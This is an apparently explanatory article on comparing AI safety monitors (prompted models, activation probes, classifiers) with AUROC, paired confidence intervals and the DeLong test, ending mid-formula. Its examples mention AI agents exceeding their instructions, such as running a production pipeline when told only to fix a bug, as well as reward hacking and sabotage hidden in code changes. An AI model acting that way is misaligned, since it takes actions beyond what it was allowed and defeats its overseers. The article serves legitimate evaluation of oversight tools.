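# Statistical comparison of AI monitors and risk detectors on shared test data

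## Monitors, risk scores and the area under the ROC curve

An AI monitor, or detector, is a system that gives a risk score to the behaviour or output of another AI system, so that people or software can act on the cases that look dangerous, deceptive or wrong. Developers use monitors to catch users who want help with a cyberattack, or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line) that go beyond their instructions. There are usually several candidate monitors for a job. To choose between them, a developer runs them all on the same test cases, for which the correct labels are known, and compares the results. Statistical methods are then used to estimate how far the results would hold on other cases. Many of these methods come from medicine, where radiologists had to compare imaging techniques long before language models existed.

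### Kinds of monitor

The most direct kind of monitor is a prompted language model, a general-purpose model that reads the case together with written instructions and replies with a verdict or a number. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 such models read 2,904 transcripts of coding agents and scored each from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One purpose is to detect reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of its task (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

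An activation probe is a small model that takes as input a language model's activations rather than text. Activations are the internal numbers the language model computes as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies the activations at each token by learned weights, adds up the products and averages the result over all tokens. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect cyber-offensive requests, and Google now runs misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

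A trained classifier needs an amount of computation between that of the other two. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a classification, then trained the whole model on labelled examples. They compared all three kinds of monitor on the same data, and their probes did about as well as medium-sized prompted or trained models while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

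In practice, developers combine several kinds of monitor in layers, and they have to choose between candidate monitors for each layer. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain for the company's internal traffic: activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, then an investigative agent, followed by further automated investigation and human responders.

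### From a score to a curve

In this example, two monitors, A and B, have each scored the same nine transcripts. The risk is present in four of them (the positives, P1 to P4) and absent in five (the negatives, N1 to N5).

| Test case | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 8 |
| P2 | 7 | 6 |
| P3 | 6 | 3 |
| P4 | 4 | 5 |
| N1 | 5 | 6 |
| N2 | 3 | 4 |
| N3 | 2 | 2 |
| N4 | 2 | 1 |
| N5 | 1 | 3 |

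A case is flagged when its score is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5, monitor A flags P1, P2 and P3 and none of the negatives. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of positives that it flags, is 3/4 or 0.75. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of negatives that it flags, is 0. If the threshold is lowered to 3, A also flags P4 but raises a false alarm on N1, so the TPR rises to 1 and the FPR to 1/5, or 0.20.

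| Threshold | A: TPR | A: FPR | B: TPR | B: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins the points for all the pairs of rates, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The name comes from its first use on radar signals. A perfect monitor's curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top, while the curve of a monitor that scores at random stays near the diagonal.

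At a threshold of 4, the two monitors have identical rates, so an evaluator who tried only that threshold would have called them tied. There is also no reason to give both monitors the same threshold, because a score of 4 from A may represent a different level of risk than a 4 from B. The right threshold depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are. OpenAI wants its first-layer probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*; a flag at that layer only sends the case to the next one.

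Some monitors do not give a score. The prompted models that Kramár and colleagues tested return only a verdict, which fixes a single point on the plot. McKenzie and colleagues got a score from a prompted model by giving it two possible continuations of its prompt, one calling the case high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and converting the probabilities it assigned to them into a score.

### The area as a probability

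The usual one-number summary of a ROC curve is the area under it, the AUROC. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and about 0.5 for a random one. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half.

The ROC curve is drawn one case at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. With four positives and five negatives, each positive moves the curve up by a quarter of the height, and each negative moves it right by a fifth of the width. Each move to the right adds a strip under the curve. The strip's height is the share of positives already plotted, which are the ones that scored above that negative. The area under the curve is therefore the share of all positive–negative pairs in which the positive scored higher. When a positive and a negative tie, the curve moves diagonally and adds half a rectangle, so the pair counts as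 half.

With m positives scoring x₁ to xₘ and n negatives scoring y₁ to yₙ, the formula is

AUROC = (1 / mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ S(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where S is 1 if xᵢ is greater than yⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if xᵢ is smaller. Statisticians know the double sum as the Mann–Whitney (or Wilcoxon) statistic. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, brought the equivalence to radiologists. They stressed that it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, which is convenient for monitors, whose scores often pile up on a few round numbers.

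The four positives and five negatives make 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. For monitor A, the positives with scores of 9, 7 and 6 are each above all five negatives, which gives 15 correctly ranked pairs. The positive with a score of 4 is above four negatives and below the one with a score of 5, which gives 4 more. The AUROC is 19/20 = 0.95.

Monitor B takes slightly more care because of its ties:

- P1 (8) is above all five negatives: 5 points.
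- P2 (6) is above four and ties with N1: 4.5 points.
- P3 (3) is above two, ties with N5 and is below two: 2.5 points.
- P4 (5) is above four and below N1: 4 points.

The total is 16 out of 20, an AUROC of 0.80.

### What the area leaves out

The formula uses only the order of the scores. If all of monitor A's scores were divided by a hundred, its AUROC would still be 0.95, although a threshold of 5 would now flag nothing. AUROC therefore does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores as 80% likely to be harmful are harmful.

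A monitor that scores everything low can still put cases in the right order, but the low scores matter when a team acts on a particular score. In one of Apollo Research's transcripts, an agent told only to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 gave the transcript a 7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it a 2, so a team that reviews everything from 7 upwards would catch the incident with GPT-5.5 but miss it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Apollo Research measured ordering and calibration separately. Claude Opus 4.8 ordered the transcripts best, while GPT-5.5 had the smallest average distance from the reference scores.

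AUROC also doesn't depend on how common the risk is. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, count this as an advantage because it makes curves from different data sets easier to compare. If every negative in the table were copied a thousand times, monitor A would keep its AUROC of 0.95, because the share of pairs in the right order would not change. But a much larger share of its flags would be wrong. At a threshold of 3, monitor A flagged five of the nine cases and was right about four of them. If the same rates held in a deployment where one case in a thousand is positive, then out of 100,000 cases A would flag all 100 positives along with 19,980 negatives, and about one flag in 200 would be right. Test sets rarely match deployment in how common the risk is. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, balanced theirs so that half the examples were high-stakes.

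A monitor with a high AUROC can still have a poor TPR at the low false positive rates that deployment requires. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of positives when the false positive rate was limited to 5%. Still, AUROC is a sensible first measure when no one has chosen a threshold yet.

### The test set as a sample

Monitor A's AUROC of 0.95 was measured on nine transcripts, but the evaluator cares about the wider population of cases that those transcripts stand for. A different draw from that population would have produced a different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating the questions in any AI evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. *Sampling error* is the difference between the result on the draw and the result on the whole population, and it can be large with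 only nine cases. For example, if P3 had been a transcript that B scored 7 instead of 3, B's AUROC would have been 0.925, and most of the gap to A would have disappeared.

The *standard error* is the typical size of the sampling error. For a simple share p of n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Monitor A's TPR of 0.75, measured on four positives, has a standard error of about 0.22. With 400 positives, a hundred times as many, the standard error would be about 0.02, a tenth as large.

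AUROC needs a longer formula, because each case appears in many pairs and the 20 pairs are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Hanley and McNeil give

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / mn }

Here θ is the AUROC, Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. For monitor A, Q₁ = 0.9125, Q₂ = 0.91, and the standard error is about 0.07. Monitor B's is roughly twice that. Hanley and McNeil's example used a single reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, with an AUROC of 0.893 and a standard error of 0.032.

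A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, commonly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the brain scans, it runs from about 0.83 to 0.96. For monitor A, the same formula gives 0.81 to 1.09. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so nine cases are clearly too few for this approximation. The 95% means that if many evaluators each drew a fresh test set and computed an interval in a valid way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the population value. This does not imply that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing it, but the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

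A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if A and B had the same AUROC in the wider population and every other assumption of the analysis were true. Tests of two AUROCs, such as DeLong's, usually measure extremeness as the gap divided by its standard error. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 ways to misread p-values and related quantities, two of which are very common in comparisons of monitors. One is to read a p-value of 0.04 as a 4% chance that the monitors are equally good, although the calculation assumes that they are. The other is to take a p-value of 0.40 as showing that they are equal, although the same data may fit a sizeable difference just as well. A p-value also depends on the other assumptions, including that nobody ran several analyses and kept the one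 with the smallest p-value.

Published error bars do not always measure sampling error. The error bars in McKenzie and colleagues' main comparison come from three training runs of each probe or classifier. The prompted models have none, on the grounds that their scores never vary. A prompted model does give the same AUROC every time on the same cases, but it would give a different one on a new set of cases.

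A 2026 publication on AI evaluation from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. In ExecutiveGov's summary, *benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* is performance across a broader population of similar questions. Monitor A is ahead of monitor B by 0.15 on the fixed set of nine transcripts, and that difference needs no statistical test. Before choosing A, a developer needs to know whether the gap would persist on new cases of the same kind.

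## Why overlapping confidence intervals do not decide the comparison

Treating overlapping confidence intervals as a tie misses real differences between monitors, especially when both scored the same cases. Evaluators usually publish one interval per monitor, and many readers make this mistake when they compare the intervals by eye. Each interval includes chance variation from the draw of cases, but much of that variation affects both monitors alike and cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

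Suppose monitor A has an AUROC of 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.94, and monitor B has an AUROC of 0.87, with an interval from 0.825 to 0.915. A test set of about 250 cases, half of them positive, gives intervals of roughly this width. The intervals overlap so much that each contains the other monitor's estimate. The p-value for the difference in AUROC could still be 0.33 or 0.03, depending on how strongly the two estimates are correlated, which cannot be read from the intervals.

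### The variance of a difference

The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. It is the average squared sampling error over all the test sets that the evaluator might have drawn. On any one test set, let a be the error in A's AUROC and b the error in B's. The error in the gap is then a − b, and its square is

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging each term over the possible test sets gives

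Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term contains the covariance, which is the average of ab. The covariance equals r × SE(A) × SE(B), where r is the correlation between the two errors and lies between −1 and 1.

If A and B had scored separate, independently drawn test sets, their errors would be unrelated and r would be 0. On a shared test set, r is usually positive. If the draw happens to include many hard positives, such as transcripts where an agent hid its sabotage in an ordinary-looking code change, both monitors score below their population values. An easy draw raises both scores. r can be negative if the cases that are hard for one monitor are easy for the other.

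In the example, the standard errors are 0.04/1.96 = 0.0204 for A and 0.045/1.96 = 0.0230 for B. With r = 0, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0204² + 0.0230²) = 0.0307, so the gap of 0.03 is about one standard error, which is unremarkable. With r = 0.8, the covariance term removes most of the variance and the standard error of the difference falls to 0.0139, so the same gap is 2.15 standard errors.

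| Correlation of errors (r) | Standard error of A − B | 95% interval for A − B | p-value | Smallest gap with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | −0.030 to 0.090 | 0.33 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | −0.013 to 0.073 | 0.17 | 0.043 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.057 | 0.03 | 0.027 |

All three rows are consistent with the same pair of published intervals. An evaluator needs both monitors' scores on each case to find out which row applies. The DeLong test uses those scores to estimate the covariance.

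### What overlap and non-overlap show

Two 95% intervals separate only when the gap is larger than 1.96 × (SE(A) + SE(B)). In the example that is 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.085, well above every threshold in the table. If the two standard errors are drawn as two sides of a triangle, with r as the cosine of the angle between them, the third side is the standard error of the difference. The overlap rule requires a larger gap because it uses the sum of the first two sides instead of the third. Armstrong and Poirier (2025) point out in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals* that the two calculations agree only when r is −1 and the triangle is flat.

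The rule is therefore too strict even for independent estimates. In *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations* (Wright, Klein and Wieczorek, 2017), the 90% intervals for mean commuting time in US census data are 24.20 to 24.82 minutes for Colorado and 23.95 to 24.27 for Michigan. These overlap, but the 90% interval for the difference is 0.05 to 0.75 minutes, which excludes zero. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a p-value of 0.006 when two independent 95% intervals of equal width just touch. A simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values* drew pairs of samples from populations with the same mean, and their 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time. Someone who waits for 95% intervals to separate is therefore testing at the 0.5% level instead of the intended 5%.

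Overlap is a much worse guide when the two estimates are positively correlated. If the true gap between A and B were 0.06 and the correlation r were 0.8, a paired test would detect the gap on about 99% of test sets of this size, but the separate intervals would still overlap on about 96% of them. In Armstrong and Poirier's calculations with equal standard errors, two significantly different estimates can have intervals that overlap by almost half their length at r = 0.5, and by more than 80% at r = 0.95.

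If the two intervals do not overlap, the difference between the monitors is significant at the 5% level, whatever the correlation r, because the standard error of the difference is never larger than the sum of the two monitors' standard errors. This holds only if both are valid 95% intervals. If the test set contains several runs of each task and the evaluator treated them as independent, the intervals are too narrow and can fail to overlap by chance. The result also requires that the evaluator chose the two monitors in advance, rather than picking the highest and lowest of twenty after seeing the results.

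Several refinements of the overlap rule also fail for shared test cases, because they assume independent estimates. Cumming's rule of thumb, which he states only for independent estimates, is that p is about 0.05 when the overlap is half the length of one arm of an interval (the distance from the estimate to one end). Another common suggestion is to plot 84% intervals, since two of these just touch when p is about 0.05, but this assumes similar standard errors as well as independence. With r at 0.8, the 84% intervals in the example still overlap (0.871 to 0.929 and 0.838 to 0.902), although p is 0.03. Mathieu (2025), in *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals*, constructs intervals for which overlap is a valid test when the two samples are independent.

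Greenland and colleagues note that if one 95% interval contains the other estimate, the difference will have p above 0.05. This is correct for independent estimates, because the standard error of the difference is then larger than either separate one. The rule can fail when the standard errors are equal and r is above 0.5, because the standard error of the difference is then smaller than both. In the example, the difference is significant at r = 0.8 even though each interval contains the other monitor's AUROC.

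Researchers have long judged whether two results differ by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. Cumming cites a survey that found more than 60 articles in health science journals using this rule, and Fisher was still warning authors against it in *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* (November 2026). The same problem appears in work on AI monitors. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of hallucination detectors, read overlapping AUROC intervals as a statistical tie.

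A reader with only the published intervals can at least work out how large r would have to be for the gap to reach significance:

r needed = [SE(A)² + SE(B)² − (gap/1.96)²] / [2 × SE(A) × SE(B)]

For A and B, r would have to be about 0.76 for the difference to be significant. That is plausible for two similar monitors on the same cases, so the question stays open. The required correlation is sometimes much higher. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.746 (0.67 to 0.82) for the best hallucination detector on a set of finance questions and 0.735 (0.66 to 0.81) for a rival. It names no winner, citing the overlap. This caution was very probably right, because r would have to be about 0.99 for the difference to be significant, but the overlap alone did not justify it.

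### Bars of one standard error

Many charts of AI results have error bars that extend one standard error on each side of the estimate. These bars are drawn the same way as 95% intervals but are only about half as long. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that AI developers who plot error bars almost always plot standard errors, often without a label. In one of his examples, GPT-5.5 appears to be the clear winner because its bar does not overlap the others, but the bars overlap once they are widened to 95% intervals.

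With one-standard-error bars, readers usually err by seeing a difference too readily. When two such bars just touch, the p-value for independent estimates is 0.16. Suppose monitor B had scored 0.855 with the same standard error as before. A's bar would run from 0.880 to 0.920 and B's from 0.832 to 0.878, leaving a visible gap, but the p-value would still be 0.14 if the two monitors had scored separate test sets.

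When monitors are scored on shared cases, the correlation determines whether checking one-standard-error bars for overlap is too strict or too lenient. At r = 0.5, bars that just touch happen to correspond to a p-value of about 0.05. At higher correlations, this check is also too strict. In the original example, the bars overlap from 0.880 to 0.893, but the difference is significant at r = 0.8. Relabelling or widening the bars makes each monitor's own uncertainty clearer, but comparing the monitors still requires the covariance.

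Armstrong and Poirier suggest a way to keep the familiar chart of confidence intervals. The analyst first runs the proper test on every pair of estimates. Software then searches for a confidence level at which the bars overlap for every non-significant pair and are separate for every significant one. In their main example, a reader who judged 30 comparisons by the overlap of 95% intervals would have got seven wrong, while any level from 81.7% to 86.3% gave the correct result for all 30. The chart then only displays tests the analyst has already done, and drawing it still requires access to the underlying data.

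### How large the correlation is in practice

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations (r) of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question-level scores on popular benchmarks. When two models are scored by their averages over the same questions, the sampling errors of those averages have the same correlation. If the two standard errors are equal, the standard error of the difference is √(1 − r) times its value with separate question sets, a reduction of 16% to 45%. Anthropic calls this a free reduction in variance because it requires no extra data.

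The range can be wider. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compared language models before and after fine-tuning on 100 shared questions per language. Let b be the number of questions that only the original model answered correctly, and c the number that only the fine-tuned model did. The change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

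SE = √{ (b + c) − (c − b)²/n } / n

Questions that both models got right or both got wrong add nothing to the numerator. The paired standard errors ranged from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones, depending on the model. If the variances are equal, these ratios correspond to correlations of about 0.97 and 0.17. An evaluator who assumed a typical value such as 0.5 could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the correlation.

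These figures are for accuracy. The covariance between two AUROCs is a separate quantity that depends on how both monitors rank the positives and negatives. Still, the figures suggest that r = 0 is a poor default for two monitors tested on the same cases.

### Apollo Research's comparison of 16 judges

Apollo Research's July 2026 study of coding-agent monitors illustrates how similar monitors can be and how small a difference a paired analysis can detect. In the study, 16 language models (the judges) scored 2,904 transcripts. An editing model made the transcripts by inserting failures into real coding sessions, and a filter removed results that looked implausible. The failures were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions and broader security problems. A separate pipeline of several models, which had the details of each inserted failure, then assigned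 the reference severities.

Apollo Research had graded severities, so it measured ordering with Spearman's rank correlation instead of AUROC, which requires each case to be either positive or negative. Spearman's correlation compares the order of a judge's scores with the order of the reference severities and is 1 when the two orders match. The formula for the variance of a difference applies to this measure, as it does to AUROC, and also to the study's other measure, the average distance from the reference.

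Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation with the reference, at 0.90. The Sonnet and Opus judges, all made by Anthropic, had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 with one another. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other (0.93) more closely than any judge agreed with the reference.

Two accurate judges will agree to some extent because both are close to the reference. Apollo Research therefore also correlated the judges' errors on individual transcripts, where an error is the reference severity minus the judge's score. These correlations reached 0.78 among the Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. The r in the variance formula is a different correlation, between errors in the judges' summary results across possible test sets. But if two judges misjudge the same transcripts, their summary results will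 tend to rise and fall together when the transcripts change, so separate intervals are likely to be a particularly poor guide to differences within a model family.

The study's paired intervals are for a different comparison, between each judge's performance with reasoning off and with it set to high on the same transcripts. Reasoning could not be switched off completely in two Gemini models, so their measured gains are lower bounds. Apollo Research computed a 95% interval for each judge's change by resampling the transcripts and comparing both settings on each resample. The small models that benefited gained between 0.06 and 0.09 in rank correlation. Most of the frontier models had changes indistinguishable from zero. Opus 4.8 gained only 0.012, but its interval excluded zero.

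Separate intervals would probably have hidden that gain. A rough large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.004 for a rank correlation of 0.90 on 2,900 cases, so the 95% interval extends about 0.008 on each side. Two such intervals would overlap if the correlations differed by 0.012.

With 16 judges and two measures there are 32 intervals, and one or two would be expected to exclude zero by luck even if reasoning made no difference to any judge. Opus 4.8 improved on both measures, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the measures use the same scores and are not independent evidence. The reference severities also came from language models, so the 0.012 is a gain in agreement with that pipeline. Apollo Research's staff agreed with the pipeline's severity in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand. Each interval compares a judge with itself, so it can't establish that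 Opus 4.8 is better than Sonnet 5, which came close behind at 40% of the cost. Applying the same method to the two judges' scores would test this.

### Four verdicts from one interval

A gain of 0.012 may be real and still not be worth paying for. To separate the two questions, an evaluator sets a *margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, before seeing the results. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, uses a margin to define four possible verdicts when comparing models that choose among options supplied by the caller. For AUROC, where higher is better, a margin of 0.02 gives these rules:

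| Verdict | Condition on the interval for A − B |
|---|---|
| A is superior to B | The 95% interval is entirely above 0 |
| A is non-inferior to B | The 95% interval is entirely above −0.02 |
| A and B are equivalent | The 90% interval is entirely between −0.02 and 0.02 |
| Undecided | The 95% interval contains 0 and no other condition holds |

An equivalence test uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One rules out that A is worse by the margin or more, and the other rules out that A is better by that much. *Null regions* gives one rule for all such verdicts: a claim is established when the interval lies entirely outside the range of values that would make the claim false.

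In the worked example, each of the three correlations gives a different verdict. At r = 0, the interval runs from −0.030 to 0.090. The comparison is undecided because A could be worse than B by more than the margin or better by several times the margin. At r = 0.5, the lower limit is −0.013, so A is non-inferior to B. At r = 0.8, the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.057, so A is superior, but its advantage may be too small to matter because the lower limit is well below 0.02.

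The direction of the comparison matters for non-inferiority. Suppose the developer wants to replace A with B because B is much cheaper. The relevant interval is then the one for B − A, which runs from −0.073 to 0.013 at r = 0.5. B might be worse by as much as 0.07, so the data don't support the replacement, even though the difference between the monitors is not significant (p = 0.17).

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two monitors are equal. At r = 0, the estimated difference is 0.03, and a test against a true difference of zero gives p = 0.33. A test against a true difference of 0.06 would give the same p-value, because 0.06 is just as far from the estimate as zero is. The data are therefore as compatible with a gap of three times the margin as with no gap. If non-significance were enough to call two monitors equal, someone could make a weak monitor pass as the equal of a strong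 one by testing both on very few cases.

Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports, published between 1992 and 1996, that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. Of these, 67% based the claim on a non-significant test for a difference, and only 23% used an appropriate test with a margin set in advance.

Demonstrating equivalence requires a precise comparison. *Through the looking glass* explains that no finite sample can prove two treatments exactly equal, which is why the definition needs a margin. At r = 0.8, the 90% interval in the worked example extends 0.023 on each side of the estimate. That is more than the margin, so this test set could not establish equivalence even if A and B had identical AUROCs. With four times as many cases, the standard error would halve. An observed gap of 0.005 would then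 have a 90% interval from about −0.006 to 0.016, and the monitors would count as equivalent. With an even larger test set, one monitor can be both superior and equivalent to another, meaning the difference is real but too small to matter.

The margin has to be set before the results are seen, because it is easy to find a convenient one afterwards. At r = 0, raising it from 0.02 to 0.035 would change the verdict from "undecided" to "A is non-inferior". Brom used a margin of two percentage points of accuracy, fixed in advance for one experiment and kept for the later accuracy comparisons. He says he based it on the difference that 2,000 test items could resolve, not on how serious errors are, and he recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a human review. For a monitor meant to catch sabotage, even 0.02 of AUROC might be too much to give up.

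## Testing a difference in AUROC with the DeLong method

The DeLong test is the standard way to compare two AUROCs measured on the same cases. It estimates their covariance from the monitors' scores on each case. The calculation uses only averages and variances, so a small example fits on one page.

Hanley and McNeil published an earlier method in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). A radiologist first measured the correlation between two sets of image ratings, then used a printed table to look up the implied correlation between the two AUROCs, which is the r in the formula for the variance of a difference. To construct the table, Hanley and McNeil assumed that the ratings came from underlying normal distributions.

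Monitor scores rarely fit that assumption because they often cluster at a few values. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) removed the assumption by estimating the covariance directly from the data. MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide to a statistics package, recommends the DeLong method and keeps the older one only so that users can reproduce old analyses.

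### The steps of the test

For each monitor, the DeLong method gives every case a number between 0 and 1, called a *placement*. A positive's placement is the share of negatives that the monitor scored lower, and a negative's placement is the share of positives that the monitor scored higher, with ties counting as half. A higher placement means the monitor handled the case better.

With m positives, n negatives and the same pair score S as in the AUROC formula (1, ½ or 0), the placements for one monitor are

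vᵢ = (1/n) × Σⱼ S(xᵢ, yⱼ) for positive i

wⱼ = (1/m) × Σᵢ S(xᵢ, yⱼ) for negative j

The positives' placements and the negatives' placements both average to the AUROC, because the two averages cover the same mn pairs.

To compare monitors A and B, the evaluator subtracts B's placement from A's for each case. This gives m differences for the positives and n for the negatives. Let s²₊ be the sample variance of the differences among the positives (the sum of squared deviations from their mean, divided by m − 1), and s²₋ the same quantity among the negatives, divided by n − 1. Then

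Var(A − B) = s²₊/m + s²₋/n

z = (AUROC of A − AUROC of B) / √Var(A − B)

If the two monitors have the same AUROC in the wider population, z follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A z beyond ±1.96 therefore gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 × √Var(A − B).

### The nine transcripts worked through

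Monitors A and B scored four positives and five negatives, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.80. These are their placements:

| Test case | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| P2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| P3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| *Mean of positives* | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| N1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| N2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| N3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
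| N4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| N5 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| *Mean of negatives* | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

A positive's placement is its points from the AUROC calculation divided by the number of negatives. P3 has 2.5 points under Monitor B, so its placement is 2.5/5 = 0.50.

The squared deviations of the four positive differences from 0.15 add up to 0.17. Dividing by 3 gives a variance of 0.05667, and dividing that by the four positives gives 0.01417. For the negatives the squared deviations add up to 0.10625, which gives 0.02656 after division by 4 and 0.00531 after division by 5. The rest follows:

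- Var(A − B) = 0.01417 + 0.00531 = 0.01948
- standard error = √0.01948 = 0.140
- z = 0.15/0.140 = 1.07
- p = 0.28
- 95% interval for the difference: −0.12 to 0.42

Nine transcripts are far too few for the normal approximation, so the p-value only illustrates the steps. The interval still gives a fair idea of how little we can conclude from nine transcripts. P3 alone contributes more than half of the variance.

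If the evaluator had ignored the pairing, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two AUROC variances (0.00500 for A and 0.02510 for B), giving a standard error of 0.174 and a p-value of 0.39. That sum, 0.03010, exceeds the paired variance, 0.01948, by twice the covariance. The covariance is therefore 0.00531, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. All of it comes from the negatives, mostly from N1, which both monitors ranked too high. The covariance among the positives happens to be exactly zero, because P3 was hard only for B and P4 was the only positive that A ranked below a negative.

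### Why the variance has two parts

The AUROC would vary on a new test set because both the positives and the negatives would be new samples. The sample of positives affects the AUROC through their average placement, and the variance of an average of m independent values is their variance divided by m. The same reasoning gives the term for the negatives.

These two parts already appear in Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula for the standard error, where Q₂ − θ² is the variance of the positives' placements and Q₁ − θ² is the variance of the negatives' placements. DeLong and colleagues estimated both from the observed placements and extended the calculation to covariances between monitors. Their method is based on the theory of a family of averages called U-statistics, which also explains why z is approximately normal in large samples.

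The jackknife, which leaves out one case at a time, gives the same numbers. Without P3, monitor B's other three positives have an average placement of 0.90, so its AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.90. P3's jackknife "pseudovalue" is therefore 4 × 0.80 − 3 × 0.90 = 0.50, which is also its placement. Hanley and Hajian-Tilaki described this link in *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) and concluded that for the AUROC the choice between the two methods is a matter of preference. They found pseudovalues more promising for other measures, because an analyst can leave out a case and recompute any statistic.

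DeLong's variance estimate is slightly too large on average. Each positive's placement depends on a limited number of negatives, and each negative's on a limited number of positives, which adds some spread to the placements. On the nine transcripts, an unbiased version gives a variance of 0.01625 instead of 0.01948, so p falls from 0.28 to 0.24. The bias shrinks quickly as the test set grows. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, compared the two versions in simulations with at least 50 cases in each class and found no difference of practical importance.

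### Three or more monitors

With k monitors, the same placements give a k × k covariance matrix S. The entry for monitors r and s is the covariance of their placements among the positives, divided by m, plus the covariance among the negatives, divided by n. The diagonal holds each monitor's own variance. For A and B, the matrix is

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00500 | 0.00531 |
| B | 0.00531 | 0.02510 |

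A joint test then checks the hypothesis that all k monitors have the same AUROC in the wider population. Let θ be the column of k observed AUROCs, and L a matrix with k − 1 rows, each of which subtracts one of the other monitors from the first. The test statistic is

χ² = (Lθ)ᵀ (L S Lᵀ)⁻¹ (Lθ)

In large samples, if the null hypothesis is true, the statistic χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two monitors, χ² is the square of z.

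The formula becomes simpler when all the AUROCs have the same standard error (SE) and every pair has the same correlation r:

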